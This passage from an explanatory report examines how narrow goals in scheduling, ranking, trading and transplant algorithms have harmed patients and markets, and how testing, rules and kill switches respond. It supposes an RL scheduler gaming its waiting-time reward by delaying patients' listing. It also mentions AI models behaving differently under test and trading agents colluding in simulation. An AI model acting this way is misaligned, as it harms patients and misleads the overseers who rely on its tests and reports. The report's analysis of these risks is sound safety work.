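Those scheduling studies dealt mostly with simulated patients. Narrow goals have also hurt real patients, though the best-known cases did not involve RL agents. In one, hospital staff tried to meet a waiting-time target. In the others, software made predictions about patients or ranked them by a formula, without learning by trying out decisions. The cases are still relevant to RL because each goal left out something important and a particular group suffered most of the harm.

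### A waiting-time target for American veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, wanted new patients to get a primary care appointment within 14 days, and it counted waiting times towards staff bonuses and pay rises. In 2014, the VA's inspector general checked the waits of 226 veterans in Phoenix, Arizona. Government Executive's *Inspector General Confirms Vets Waited 115 Days for Care in Phoenix* (2014) reports that they had waited 115 days on average, while Phoenix officials had reported 24. The officials had also reported that 43% of these veterans waited more than 14 days, but the true share was 85%. The investigators found that superiors had pressed schedulers to alter the times.

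Some veterans were missing from the official waiting list altogether, which put them at risk of never getting an appointment, whereas a false record does not by itself make anyone wait longer. The Washington Times (2014) reports that the final investigation found more than 3,500 veterans on an unofficial list. Keeping patients off the official list also weakens the case for hiring more doctors.

Sam Foote, a doctor who had retired from the Phoenix hospital, made the practice public that April, amid allegations that forty patients had died while waiting. In August, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* concluded that barriers to access had harmed the quality of care, but investigators could not conclusively link deaths to the delays. Official warnings about scheduling had come much earlier. *Read* (2014), a post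 by the veterans' organisation IAVA, counts 18 inspector general reports since 2005 and 42 VA facilities under investigation by late May 2014.

The head of the department resigned, and the VA removed the 14-day goal from staff performance plans. Congress passed a law that let veterans facing long waits see private doctors at public expense.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that patients with higher costs need more help. It automatically put forward patients whose predicted costs were in the top 3%, and doctors considered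 others above the 55th percentile.

The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors and discrimination. Because their care cost less, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

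The researchers then trained three new programs on the same kind of records, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each program ranked highest.

| What the program predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
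| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. The paper's better-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise their share from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until those at the threshold were equally ill. The 26.7% figure is more realistic, because a program that has to predict who will be ill would probably raise the share by less than the simulation did.

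The researchers could find the bias because they had unusual access to the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health. The software's maker then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the software predicted a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The maker and the researchers began working on a new version.

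Racial gaps also remain a concern in the formulas that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, uses to pay private health plans. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025) reports on research suggesting that changing these formulas could reduce disparities without disrupting the system. The formulas determine how much a plan receives, not which patients get a nurse, so any harm to patients would be less direct.

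### Overbooked appointments

Researchers have documented a racial disparity in the double-booking problem described earlier. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied systems that predict which patients will miss their appointments and schedule those patients in overbooked slots or the slots right after. The systems minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. According to Healthcare IT News' *Study*, the data covered about 40,000 appointments at a large outpatient clinic on the East Coast. Black patients there were more likely to miss appointments, and the standard method made them wait about 30% longer than other patients.

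This figure comes from applying the method to the clinic's records, not from timing people in a waiting room. It is good evidence of what such a system would do at that clinic, but it does not measure how many patients elsewhere have waited longer because of one.

The team also tested several remedies.

| Change to the system | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 30% | None |
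| Assume that everyone is equally likely to attend | None | 14% |
| Remove social and economic data from the predictions | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

Removing data such as postcodes and employment left a racial gap because a patient's record of missed appointments also correlates with race. Changing the goal worked better, but the most effective version has to use race explicitly, which some clinics may be reluctant to do. In an interview in Virginia Commonwealth University's *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Harris says a clinic could check for gaps by sex or any other characteristic and correct them the same way.

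Researchers are still developing such systems. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* (2025) describes a program that predicts missed appointments and recommends "strategic double booking". The predictions can also be poor. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested a model from the records company Epic on data from 92,457 patients at 12 clinics in Texas. More than 142 healthcare organisations use the model. Given one patient who missed an appointment and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who missed it only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

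The model also predicted about 14% too few missed appointments for Black patients, and about 27% too many for a mixed group that included Asian and Native American patients and people whose race was unknown. A clinic that double-booked by predicted risk would therefore double-book the mixed group more often than its attendance justified, and one that used the same predictions to decide whom to phone might miss Black patients who needed a call.

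Phoning patients who are likely to miss appointments is the more promising use of no-show predictions. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, published in August 2026, warns that such predictions could worsen disparities if clinics use them to restrict access, and recommends using them to offer reminders and transport. *Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders* (Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of phone reminders at MetroHealth, a health system in Ohio. Staff phoned high-risk patients and, according to TechTarget, offered remote appointments or transport to those who could not travel. Fewer patients missed their appointments, and the racial gap narrowed, mainly because more Black patients attended. The harm therefore depends partly on whether a clinic uses a prediction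 to double-book a patient's slot or to help the patient attend.

### Younger patients and donated livers

In 2018, the UK began allocating most donated livers with a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aims were to gain more years of life from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. It compares how long a patient can expect to live with and without the liver, but only over the next five years.

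This limit can disadvantage younger patients. Suppose a 65-year-old would live for one year without a transplant and ten with one, while a 30-year-old would live for three years without and 35 with. The transplant would add nine years to the older patient's life and 32 to the younger patient's. Within the five-year window, however, the older patient gains four years and the younger patient gains two, so the older patient gets priority. A low discount factor can distort an RL agent's choices in the same way.

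*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) found that the score used to prioritise patients had redirected livers from younger to older patients. A BBC article quoted by the blog Super Punch (2024) reports that younger people waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The score accounts for only part of this gap, because younger patients already waited longer before it was introduced in 2018, according to agediscrimination.info.

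The score has also had benefits. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and survival after transplants did not worsen. Attia and colleagues found that death rates had become equal across ages, so a defender could argue that the change corrected an earlier disadvantage for older patients. The dispute is therefore partly about values, but the five-year limit is harder to defend if the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible.

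In March 2023, specialists called for greater transparency in a letter to the *Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023). The Financial Times brought the matter to wider attention that November with the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* recounts that she discovered the score by accident and that her own liver doctors knew little about it. A monitoring report by NHS Blood and Transplant lists two changes to the score, neither of which extended the five-year window: new estimates in October 2022 and, in May 2023, the removal of any weight for being in hospital.

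### Learning systems at Greek borders and in Indian health care

Greece reopened to tourists on 1 July 2020. *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic* describes how travellers filled in a form about where they had been and received a code, which border staff used to send them for a test or let them through. From August, an RL system called Eva chose whom to test. It updated its estimates as results came in, and it explored by reserving some tests for types of traveller about whom it had little data. The main burden of this exploration on a traveller was having a swab taken.

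Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, who built Eva, estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that it found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based only on countries' epidemic statistics. Greece did not run those alternatives alongside Eva, so the comparisons rely on their own statistical estimates. Still, the task suited a learning agent because the agent's reward was close to what the government wanted and test results came back within days, whereas a missed cancer might not show up for a year.

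In India, the charity ARMMAN sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, most of them very poor. About 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone some of the women to encourage them to keep listening. Since April 2022, a system called SAHELI has chosen whom to phone. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that it has served more than 350,000 mothers.

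SAHELI models each woman as a small Markov decision process with two states, listening and not listening. The reward is one point for each week in which she listens to a message for more than 30 seconds. SAHELI uses past records to estimate how a call would change her chance of listening, then ranks the women by how much future listening a call would add. It is closely related to offline RL and does not experiment on the women to learn.

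In a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, calls chosen by the system reduced the loss of listeners by 32% compared with no calls, while calling women in rotation reduced it by 5%. The evidence that the system beat rotation is modest, because chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. In a later trial with 9,000 women, the same general approach reduced the loss by 10%, while a version trained directly to improve the choice of calls reduced it by 31%.

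Listening is itself a proxy for health. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports a trial with 34,453 women that surveyed some of them after they gave birth. In the first two of the trial's three groups, 30.6% of the women who received calls were still taking calcium, compared with 24.4% of those who received none. For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Most other answers did not differ significantly, and the third group showed no significant gain.

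The researchers also count better knowledge of the baby's birth weight as an improvement. However, 99% of both groups said they knew the weight, and an answer scored as correct only if it was at least 2.5, presumably kilograms. The question therefore seems to measure the babies' size, not what their mothers had learned.

Even the calcium result needs some caution. In the treated group, the survey covered only women who had answered the health worker's call, and these women may also be more likely to take their tablets. With 22 answers to compare, about one would probably look significant by chance. The trial also had no group of women chosen at random for calls, so it could not separate the benefit of SAHELI's choices from the benefit of the calls themselves.

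SAHELI could also overlook some women. In the trial, women who had answered no messages in the previous four weeks were ineligible for a call because their numbers might no longer work, but some of them may have needed help most. According to *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion, so the team checked fairness by income and education. Not collecting this data protects sensitive information, but it also prevents anyone from checking directly whether women of some castes get fewer calls.

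### How people do without an algorithm

People ran the system that kept veterans in Phoenix waiting, so removing the software would not remove the danger of a narrow target. People also do not reliably correct a biased program. In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. If doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

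The comparison between software and staff is less clear for overbooking. Samorani and colleagues compared computed schedules with one another, not with schedules made by receptionists. A receptionist who double-books at random would treat both groups alike, but one who remembers who missed earlier appointments might produce a similar gap to the software's. There is no good figure for how common each practice is.

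The newer systems for allocating livers and calling mothers did better overall than the simpler arrangements they replaced or competed with. This is a reason to try improving the systems' goals before abandoning the systems, especially since changing one label removed most of the measured bias in the American software.

### What carries over to learning agents

An RL agent could find the Phoenix shortcut without pressure from superiors. Suppose it is rewarded for shorter average recorded waits, each wait is counted from the day the patient joins the official list, and the agent decides when to add each patient. If the next appointment is 115 days away, the agent can add the patient on day 91 and record a wait of 24 days. It might discover this by trial and error in a simulator within hours. It would then delay listing every patient, whereas a clerk told to do so could refuse or tell a journalist.

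The agent could do this only because someone let it decide when the waiting-time clock started. A person who read the reward and the list of possible actions could spot the problem before any patient was involved, and fix it by starting the clock at referral. Similarly, the published weights of Liu and colleagues' operating-room reward were enough to reveal its flaws. Nobody can inspect a clerk's motives that way, and in Phoenix the public knew about the 14-day goal but not about the pressure to falsify records.

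However, reading an algorithm's goal is often not enough to reveal the harm. The problem with "predict next year's cost" shows only when someone compares the scores with patients' illnesses, which requires data on health and race as well as access to the software. Meredith did not know that a score existed, and other patients may not either. An RL agent is harder still to check, because its policy may exploit a gap that is hard to see in the reward.

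Testers can make up for some of this by running a frozen policy on thousands of invented patients and changing one detail at a time, such as age or record of missed appointments. They can also train several agents on the same data with different rewards, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with their three predictions, and compare who gets care under each. A hospital can't test its receptionists this way, because it can't rerun a year of their decisions under a different bonus scheme. But managers whose own bonuses depend on recorded waits may have little reason to run these tests.

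## Tests, rules and emergency stops in trading and in hospitals

Managers who could lose from an honest test may not run one unless a rule requires it. EU law has required firms that trade by algorithm to test their algorithms since 2018, while hospitals mostly decide for themselves what to check in their appointment-booking software. But regulators gave little thought to learning agents when they wrote the trading rules, which work better against a faulty order than against an agent that has learned a bad policy.

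### What a trading firm must do

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm to do two things before using a new or substantially updated trading algorithm: test it in an environment separate from live trading, and get approval from a person chosen by senior management. The testing must ensure that the algorithm does nothing unintended, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in a stressed market. The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's positions, on the price, value and number of its orders, and on how many assets and trading venues it uses.

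Once a year, the firm must run a stress test at twice the highest message traffic and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This tests whether the computers can handle the load, not whether the policy is sensible. The program that sold E-minis in May 2010 would probably have passed, since it kept following its instructions while the market collapsed. The duty to avoid disorderly trading is more relevant, but the firm would have discovered the problem only by simulating a market with too few buyers.

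While an algorithm is in use, the firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. The kill function cannot undo completed trades, so the firm may be left holding whatever its agent has just bought. The firm must also be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client.

In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, issued non-binding guidance on these duties. According to the text in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), an agent that splits up a large order, like the broker's agent described earlier, counts as algorithmic trading even if a person approves each order. Under the guidance, a firm should also consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine learning component.

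ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if an agent learns overnight and raises its typical order size by 1% each time, its orders double in 70 nights. A firm could catch this by comparing each new policy with the last one it tested instead of the previous night's.

Other controls check each order before it reaches the market. They reject orders priced too far from the current price, cap order value and volume, and limit how often an algorithm can repeat itself. ESMA expects firms to apply the caps to the whole order as well as to the slices. If a fault makes the broker's agent start again each time it sells its 10,000 shares, each slice will look normal while the total keeps growing. After a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, ESMA and national regulators reviewed these controls and found that most firms had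 them, but that they were not always robust.

The American market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price, size or duplication suggests a mistake. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted it six months after the 2010 flash crash. A broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. According to *Market Access*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, the rule protects the stability of the financial system, among other things. But an agent that sells ordinary amounts at a bad moment can pass all these checks, and the rule does not require a broker to test the program that produces the orders. The rule also covers only securities, so it would not have applied to the E-mini futures that the mutual fund company sold in 2010.

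### Price bands and market-wide halts

Exchanges have safeguards that respond to price moves, whatever the cause. The investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes the American ones. Each share has a band around its average price over the past five minutes, and nobody can trade it outside that band. For most shares, the band is 5%, 10% or 20% either way, depending on the share's price and type. The cheapest shares have a separate formula. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

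Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in shares and futures together when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading for 15 minutes if they happen before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

The index fell well past 7% on 6 May 2010, so the present rules would have halted the whole market that afternoon, instead of only the E-mini for five seconds. The bands would also have prevented trades at one cent or $100,000. But a band moves with the average price. A share that loses 1% a minute can lose 45% of its value in an hour without leaving a 5% band, because its five-minute average is never more than about 3% above the current price.

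| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | An agent that behaves badly in a simulated crisis | Harm that depends on other firms' agents |
| Limits on orders | A mistaken or endlessly repeated order | Normal orders from many firms at once |
| Kill function | One firm's agent going visibly wrong | Harm from trades already completed |
| Price band | A sudden jump or fall in one share | A steady fall over an hour |
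| Market-wide halt | A fall of 7% or more in the index in a day | A crash in a few shares |

None of the price-based safeguards would detect the collusion that Dou and colleagues found in simulation, because colluding agents move prices too little to trigger them. The EU also requires firms to monitor their trading for manipulation, but they can examine only their own and their clients' orders.

### What one firm's test leaves out

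In the earlier example, twenty funds each sell when a share falls to 98. If each sale lowers the price by 0.1, a firm that tests its agent alone will see the price fall to 97.9 and have no reason to hold the agent back. When all twenty funds sell, the price falls to 96. If each sale lowers the price by 0.5, the price falls to 97.5 in the test and to 88 in the market. The share can therefore lose a tenth of its value even if every firm's agent passes an honest test.

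A better simulator would help only partly. Firms keep their policies secret from competitors, and the traders in old records cannot react to the new agent. Competitors may also change their agents after the test. The European rules let a firm test in an environment that a trading venue or software vendor provides, so several firms could test their agents there together. The rules do not require this.

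Tests may also be a poor guide to how LLM agents will behave. Breeden points to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. A Q-learner cannot recognise a test, but it too could behave differently if live trading produced situations that were rare in the test market.

The Bank of England and the FCA run a consortium of people from finance, technology firms and universities, and some of its members want tests that involve several firms. According to the June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), they suggested that supervisors ask whether the whole system can observe, test and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm can use them safely. They noted that some errors may spread slowly and show up only when someone compares firms. These are the members' views, not official policy.

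Project Logos is an early attempt at a test of this kind. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), LLM agents will act as portfolio managers in this market, and researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules to learn when the agents' decisions become more alike. A separate BIS outline, also titled *Project Logos*, adds that the researchers will examine stress and try out interventions, then produce a proof of concept and a report. The project's page, last updated on 4 June 2026, described the work as ongoing and gave no results. Any results will be weak evidence about RL agents that split up orders, because the LLM agents in Project Logos choose what to hold.

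In her speech of 30 June, Breeden described this work as a way to explore remedies. One would build public policy goals into the agents' objectives, which for an RL agent means adding a term to the reward. Another would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, though Breeden raised this as a question to study and did not propose a rule. Since exchanges can already halt all trading after a large fall, a new stop would have to act earlier or apply only to AI agents. To stop only the agents, an exchange would need to know within seconds which orders came from them. It would also need to distinguish a faulty agent from one selling for a good reason.

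International guidance is less specific. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of the major economies, published 12 draft "sound practices" for AI on 10 June 2026. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists their subjects. Four concern governance, such as board oversight and the place of AI in risk management. Six cover a system's life cycle, from risk assessment and model choice to data, explainability, performance and human oversight. The other two deal with cyber and related risks. Mondaq (2026) reports that the FSB does not intend the practices as an international standard and planned a final version for October. The practices mainly concern how an institution runs its own systems, so a bank could follow all 12 without learning how its agent behaves among other banks'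 agents.

Incident reports could reveal some of what separate tests miss. According to Legal 500, the FCA said on 19 October 2026 that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA also wants continuous checks on agents and expects firms to keep fallback options. If five firms each reported that a loss limit had stopped an agent from selling as prices fell, the regulator could notice the shared pattern before it caused a crash. But firms report what they regard as failures, and a firm may never record an incident if its agent makes money by worsening a fall in prices.

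### Estimating a new schedule from old records

A hospital has less to fear from competitors' secret agents, but it cannot rerun last year with a different schedule. It can try to estimate from last year's records how a new policy would have done, a method called off-policy evaluation. The simplest version gives each past patient a weight:

estimated result = (1/n) × Σ [π(a|s) / b(a|s)] × outcome

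Here n is the number of patients, and the sum Σ runs over all of them. For a patient in state s who received action a, b(a|s) is the probability that staff would choose that action, and π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would. Patients therefore count for more if they received the treatment the new policy would have chosen.

Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 similar patients. Receptionists gave ten of them an early appointment, and eight of those got a timely diagnosis. The other 990 waited the usual time, and 70% of them got a timely diagnosis. A new policy would give half of all such patients an early appointment. Each of the ten early patients has a weight of 50 (0.5 divided by 0.01), and each of the others has a weight of about 0.5. The estimated rate of timely diagnosis under the new policy is 75%.

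If one fewer of the ten had been diagnosed in time, the estimate would have been 70%, no better than with the usual wait. The effective sample size, a standard measure of how much information the weighted records provide, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 40, so the 1,000 records are roughly as informative as 40 collected under the new policy would be. If staff had never given anyone an early appointment, there would be no early patients to reweight. Every patient would have a weight of 0.5, and with 70% diagnosed in time, the formula would give a misleadingly low estimate of 35%.

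The weights also multiply when a policy makes several decisions about the same patient, so a weight of 2 at each of ten decisions gives a total weight of 1,024. Researchers can avoid such extreme weights by building a model that predicts outcomes, but then they rely on the model being right about patients unlike those in the records. Zhao recommends using at least two kinds of estimator, but warns that even when they agree they may share a false assumption.

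Two such assumptions matter a lot in scheduling. The first is that the records include everything that affected both who got an early appointment and the patients' outcomes. The receptionists may have chosen the ten early patients because they sounded ill on the phone, which the records would not show. Early appointments would then look less useful than they are, and reweighting could not correct for this. The second is that each patient's outcome does not depend on anyone else's appointment. An early slot may have worked well when only 1% of patients got one, but if half of them are given one, the early slots may run out.

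### The evidence ladder, rung by rung

Zhao's *Evidence Ladder* of September 2026 places estimation on only the third of six rungs. Higher rungs add to the lower ones without replacing them. The ten-clinic booking agent from earlier sections can serve as an example.

At the first rung, formulation, the clinics would check whether the task makes clinical sense. They would record who chose the reward, whose outcomes count and which rules the agent may never break. Zhao advises against expressing those rules only as large penalties, because an optimiser can accept a penalty if it gains enough reward elsewhere. The simulated operating rooms of Liu and colleagues had this weakness, since points for planned operations could outweigh an emergency patient's surgery. The clinics should also vary the reward weights slightly. Zhao considers it a fault in the specification if a small change leads to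 a very different schedule. This check would have exposed the problem, before anyone trained an agent, in the invented clinic that switched from follow-ups to new patients when the value of a found case passed 25 points.

The next step is identification, which means checking whether the old records can support the comparison. The clinics would look for actions that staff rarely took and for decisions whose reasons were not recorded. They should also test on a later period than the one used for training, because a random split puts patients from the same months in both halves and so hides changes in practice over time.

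After estimating the policy's value, the clinics would stress-test it. They could simulate a surge in demand or a doctor's absence, or change the definition of a late diagnosis, and check the results for each group of patients. Zhao wants a study to state the range of conditions in which the policy remains acceptable. The simulation studies of operating rooms and heart scans reached about this stage of testing, and neither had yet tried its policy with working staff.

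The fifth rung is a prospective study, which can begin with a silent trial. The agent receives live requests and proposes bookings, but only the researchers see the proposals, and receptionists book patients as usual. The trial can reveal missing data, impossible bookings and urgent patients whom the agent would have put last, but not how patients would have fared under the agent's schedule or how receptionists would have responded to it. The clinics could then let receptionists see the proposals and accept or reject them, and record every rejection. This tests the agent and the staff together, and together they may produce quite different schedules from the agent alone.

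A staged rollout would start the agent in two clinics, chosen at random, while the other eight serve as a comparison. This puts fewer patients at risk but also provides less evidence. In the earlier example, each clinic expected five late diagnoses a year, and the new scheduler raised that to eight. Over three months, two clinics would expect 2.5 late diagnoses without the new scheduler and four with it. Even without it, they would have four or more by chance about a quarter of the time, and some cases would be discovered only after the three months. It would help to also track something more frequent, such as how long patients with warning signs wait.

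The last step is monitoring after launch. The clinics would track what the agent does, how each group of patients fares and how often staff override the agent. This can reveal harm that builds up slowly, for instance if the same patients repeatedly get the last appointment. The clinics would decide before launch what would make them return to an earlier version.

Zhao proposes that each study publish an "evidence card" showing the highest rung the study has reached. A hospital could then tell whether a vendor's claim rests on a simulation or on results from working clinics. But the ladder is one researcher's proposal, and hospitals have no duty to follow it.

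### Which agents the law covers

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for a health facility's administrative support, including appointment scheduling, from the definition of a medical device. Hospitals could therefore start using an ordinary RL scheduler without the evidence that a regulator might require for a device. The exclusion may not cover software that also analyses a patient's medical information to judge how urgently they need treatment.

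Under the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, suppliers must show that high-risk systems meet strict requirements before selling them. The Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, but not ordinary appointment booking. The sepsis agents of Ozoemelam and colleagues, which choose between remote monitoring and intensive care, come close to triage. Cheng and colleagues' agent for requesting ward beds is harder to classify, because it works in an emergency department but does not rank the patients. The Act set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest, so suppliers need to check which date is in force.

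AI trading is not currently on the high-risk list either, according to the ESMA guidance in RegAlert, though the EU reviews the list every year. Trading agents must still meet the general testing rules for algorithms. Ordinary hospital schedulers face no closely similar testing rules, although laws on privacy, discrimination and negligence still apply. The distinction between triage and booking makes sense for harm to one person in an emergency, but it works poorly for harm across a population. At the invented clinic, the failure to find disease came entirely from routine appointments, for which neither law requires special checks.

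### A running record of the reward

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that could fill part of this gap. A Reward Report records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal and what would make them reconsider it. The designers update the report while the system is in use. Gilbert and colleagues argue that model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with trained models, are not enough because they do not cover how a system and its surroundings change each other.

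Such changes can matter in scheduling, for instance if family doctors respond to long routine waits by marking more patients as urgent. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) calls this exogenous feedback, meaning feedback from outside the environment the designers specified. Designers can rarely predict it, so the Center suggests documenting it as it appears. The table applies the Center's six-part template to the invented booking agent.

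| Part of the report | What the clinics might write |
|---|---|
| System details | Ten clinics; policy frozen on 1 March; named manager responsible |
| Optimisation intent | One point per patient seen and 25 per case of disease found; why a simple rule was not enough |
| Institutional interface | Effects on patients, receptionists and family doctors; how each can object |
| Implementation | Information and actions available to the agent; discount factor; what the simulator leaves out |
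| Evaluation | Waits and late diagnoses by group, compared with the old schedule |
| Maintenance | Review every three months; return to the old schedule if urgent waits rise by 10% |

A log of changes goes at the end. An entry for June might record that urgent referrals had risen by a fifth, that managers suspected family doctors were reacting to long routine waits, and that the clinics had reserved more routine slots. Without the log, a later manager might see only that the agent was scheduling fewer urgent patients per day, and adjust its reward function for the wrong reason.

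The published examples include a film recommender, a game-playing program, a traffic controller and a chatbot, but no hospital. They show how to fill in the template but do not test whether doing so prevents harm. A report also depends on its writers' honesty. Officials in Phoenix could easily have written "shorter waits" under optimisation intent while their staff falsified the waiting times. A trading firm would be reluctant to publish the reward and state of an agent that earns it money, though it could give the report to a regulator in confidence.

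### When a stop does harm

An emergency stop helps only if stopping is safer than continuing. In the experiment on LLM traders, freezing the agents' new orders removed their effect on the crash, because the agents had been selling and the simulated bargain hunters kept buying. A market maker's kill function can make a crash worse, because it also cancels offers to buy. If many market makers stop trading after the same fall in price, sellers lose their buyers all at once, much as they did in May 2010.

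A halt for the whole market treats everyone alike, but it can leave people who need cash unable to sell. Suppose a fund owes its investors $10 million by the end of the day and plans to sell shares to raise it. A 15-minute halt is a nuisance. If the market closes for the day, the fund may have to sell bonds or foreign shares instead, which spreads the selling to markets that were calm. Traders who expect a closure also have a reason to sell before it comes. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts at falls of 5% and 7%. They closed the market early on two days in the first week, and the regulator suspended them because it judged that they did more harm than good.

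Stopping an AI system can also interrupt services unrelated to the fault. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (February 2026), members gave the example of a kill switch that shuts off one system and impedes payments across the financial system. They also said agents may act too fast for the usual chain of human decisions to stop them. In the last milliseconds of the E-mini's fall in 2010, only an automatic stop could have acted in time.

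Speed matters less in a hospital than in trading, but patients keep arriving after the scheduler stops. Suppose an agent handles 200 booking requests a day and the remaining staff can handle 60 by hand. After three days without the agent, 420 people have no appointment. If the hospital can then book 20 more people a day than usual, clearing the backlog takes three weeks. Urgent patients may be among those waiting, and staff working through requests in order of arrival might not find them quickly.

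A hospital can reduce this harm by planning what will replace the agent. It could keep existing appointments and use the last tested version of the policy for new requests. That works if recent learning caused the problem, but not if the patients or staffing have changed. The hospital could instead use a simple written rule. Such rules did about as well as the learned policies in the simulation studies of hospital scheduling, so using one for a few weeks might do patients little harm. The hospital needs to have the rule ready and enough staff trained to apply it before the agent stops, because receptionists who have not booked patients by hand for two years will be slow.

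## Whether failures should be looked for before deployment

A test costs money, and a hospital that spends three months testing a scheduler goes without it for those three months. The argument for testing anyway has four premises:

1. Some failures of learning agents would be large, fast or hard to undo.
2. The people who deploy an agent do not bear the full cost of its failures.
3. Testers can find some of these failures before anyone uses the agent.
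4. Finding them costs less than waiting for them to happen.

Therefore, firms and hospitals should look for such failures before deployment.

If "costs" covers everyone's costs, the conclusion nearly follows from the last premise alone. The other premises help explain why the last one might be true and who would have to act. A firm that bore the full cost of its agent's failures would have good reason to test without being told to, so premise 2 is mainly an argument for making testing compulsory. All four premises must also concern the same failures, because the risk of a market collapse does not justify a test that can only catch duplicate orders.

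### Who loses when a crash reverses?

Flash crashes mostly reverse, which makes it harder to argue that they do lasting damage. An investor who held shares through the crash of May 2010 lost very little because of it. People who sold at the bottom lost roughly what the buyers gained, and the exchanges cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices.

The main losers are people who cannot wait for the recovery. Suppose an investor borrows $140,000 to buy $200,000 of shares. The investor's own stake is $60,000, or 30% of the shares' value, and the lender may sell the shares if it falls below 25%. A 10% fall in price reduces the stake to $40,000 out of $180,000, or 22%, so the lender sells. The price recovers twenty minutes later, but the investor has already lost $20,000, a third of the original stake.

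Somebody else bought those shares cheaply, so much of this loss is a transfer. The damage is greater if forced sales lead to more forced sales and the price stays down. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised this danger in a speech on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). According to TNOnline's *Fed*, a Brazilian news report, he warned that heavy borrowing by hedge funds could lead to rapid, cascading sales if AI investments lost value.

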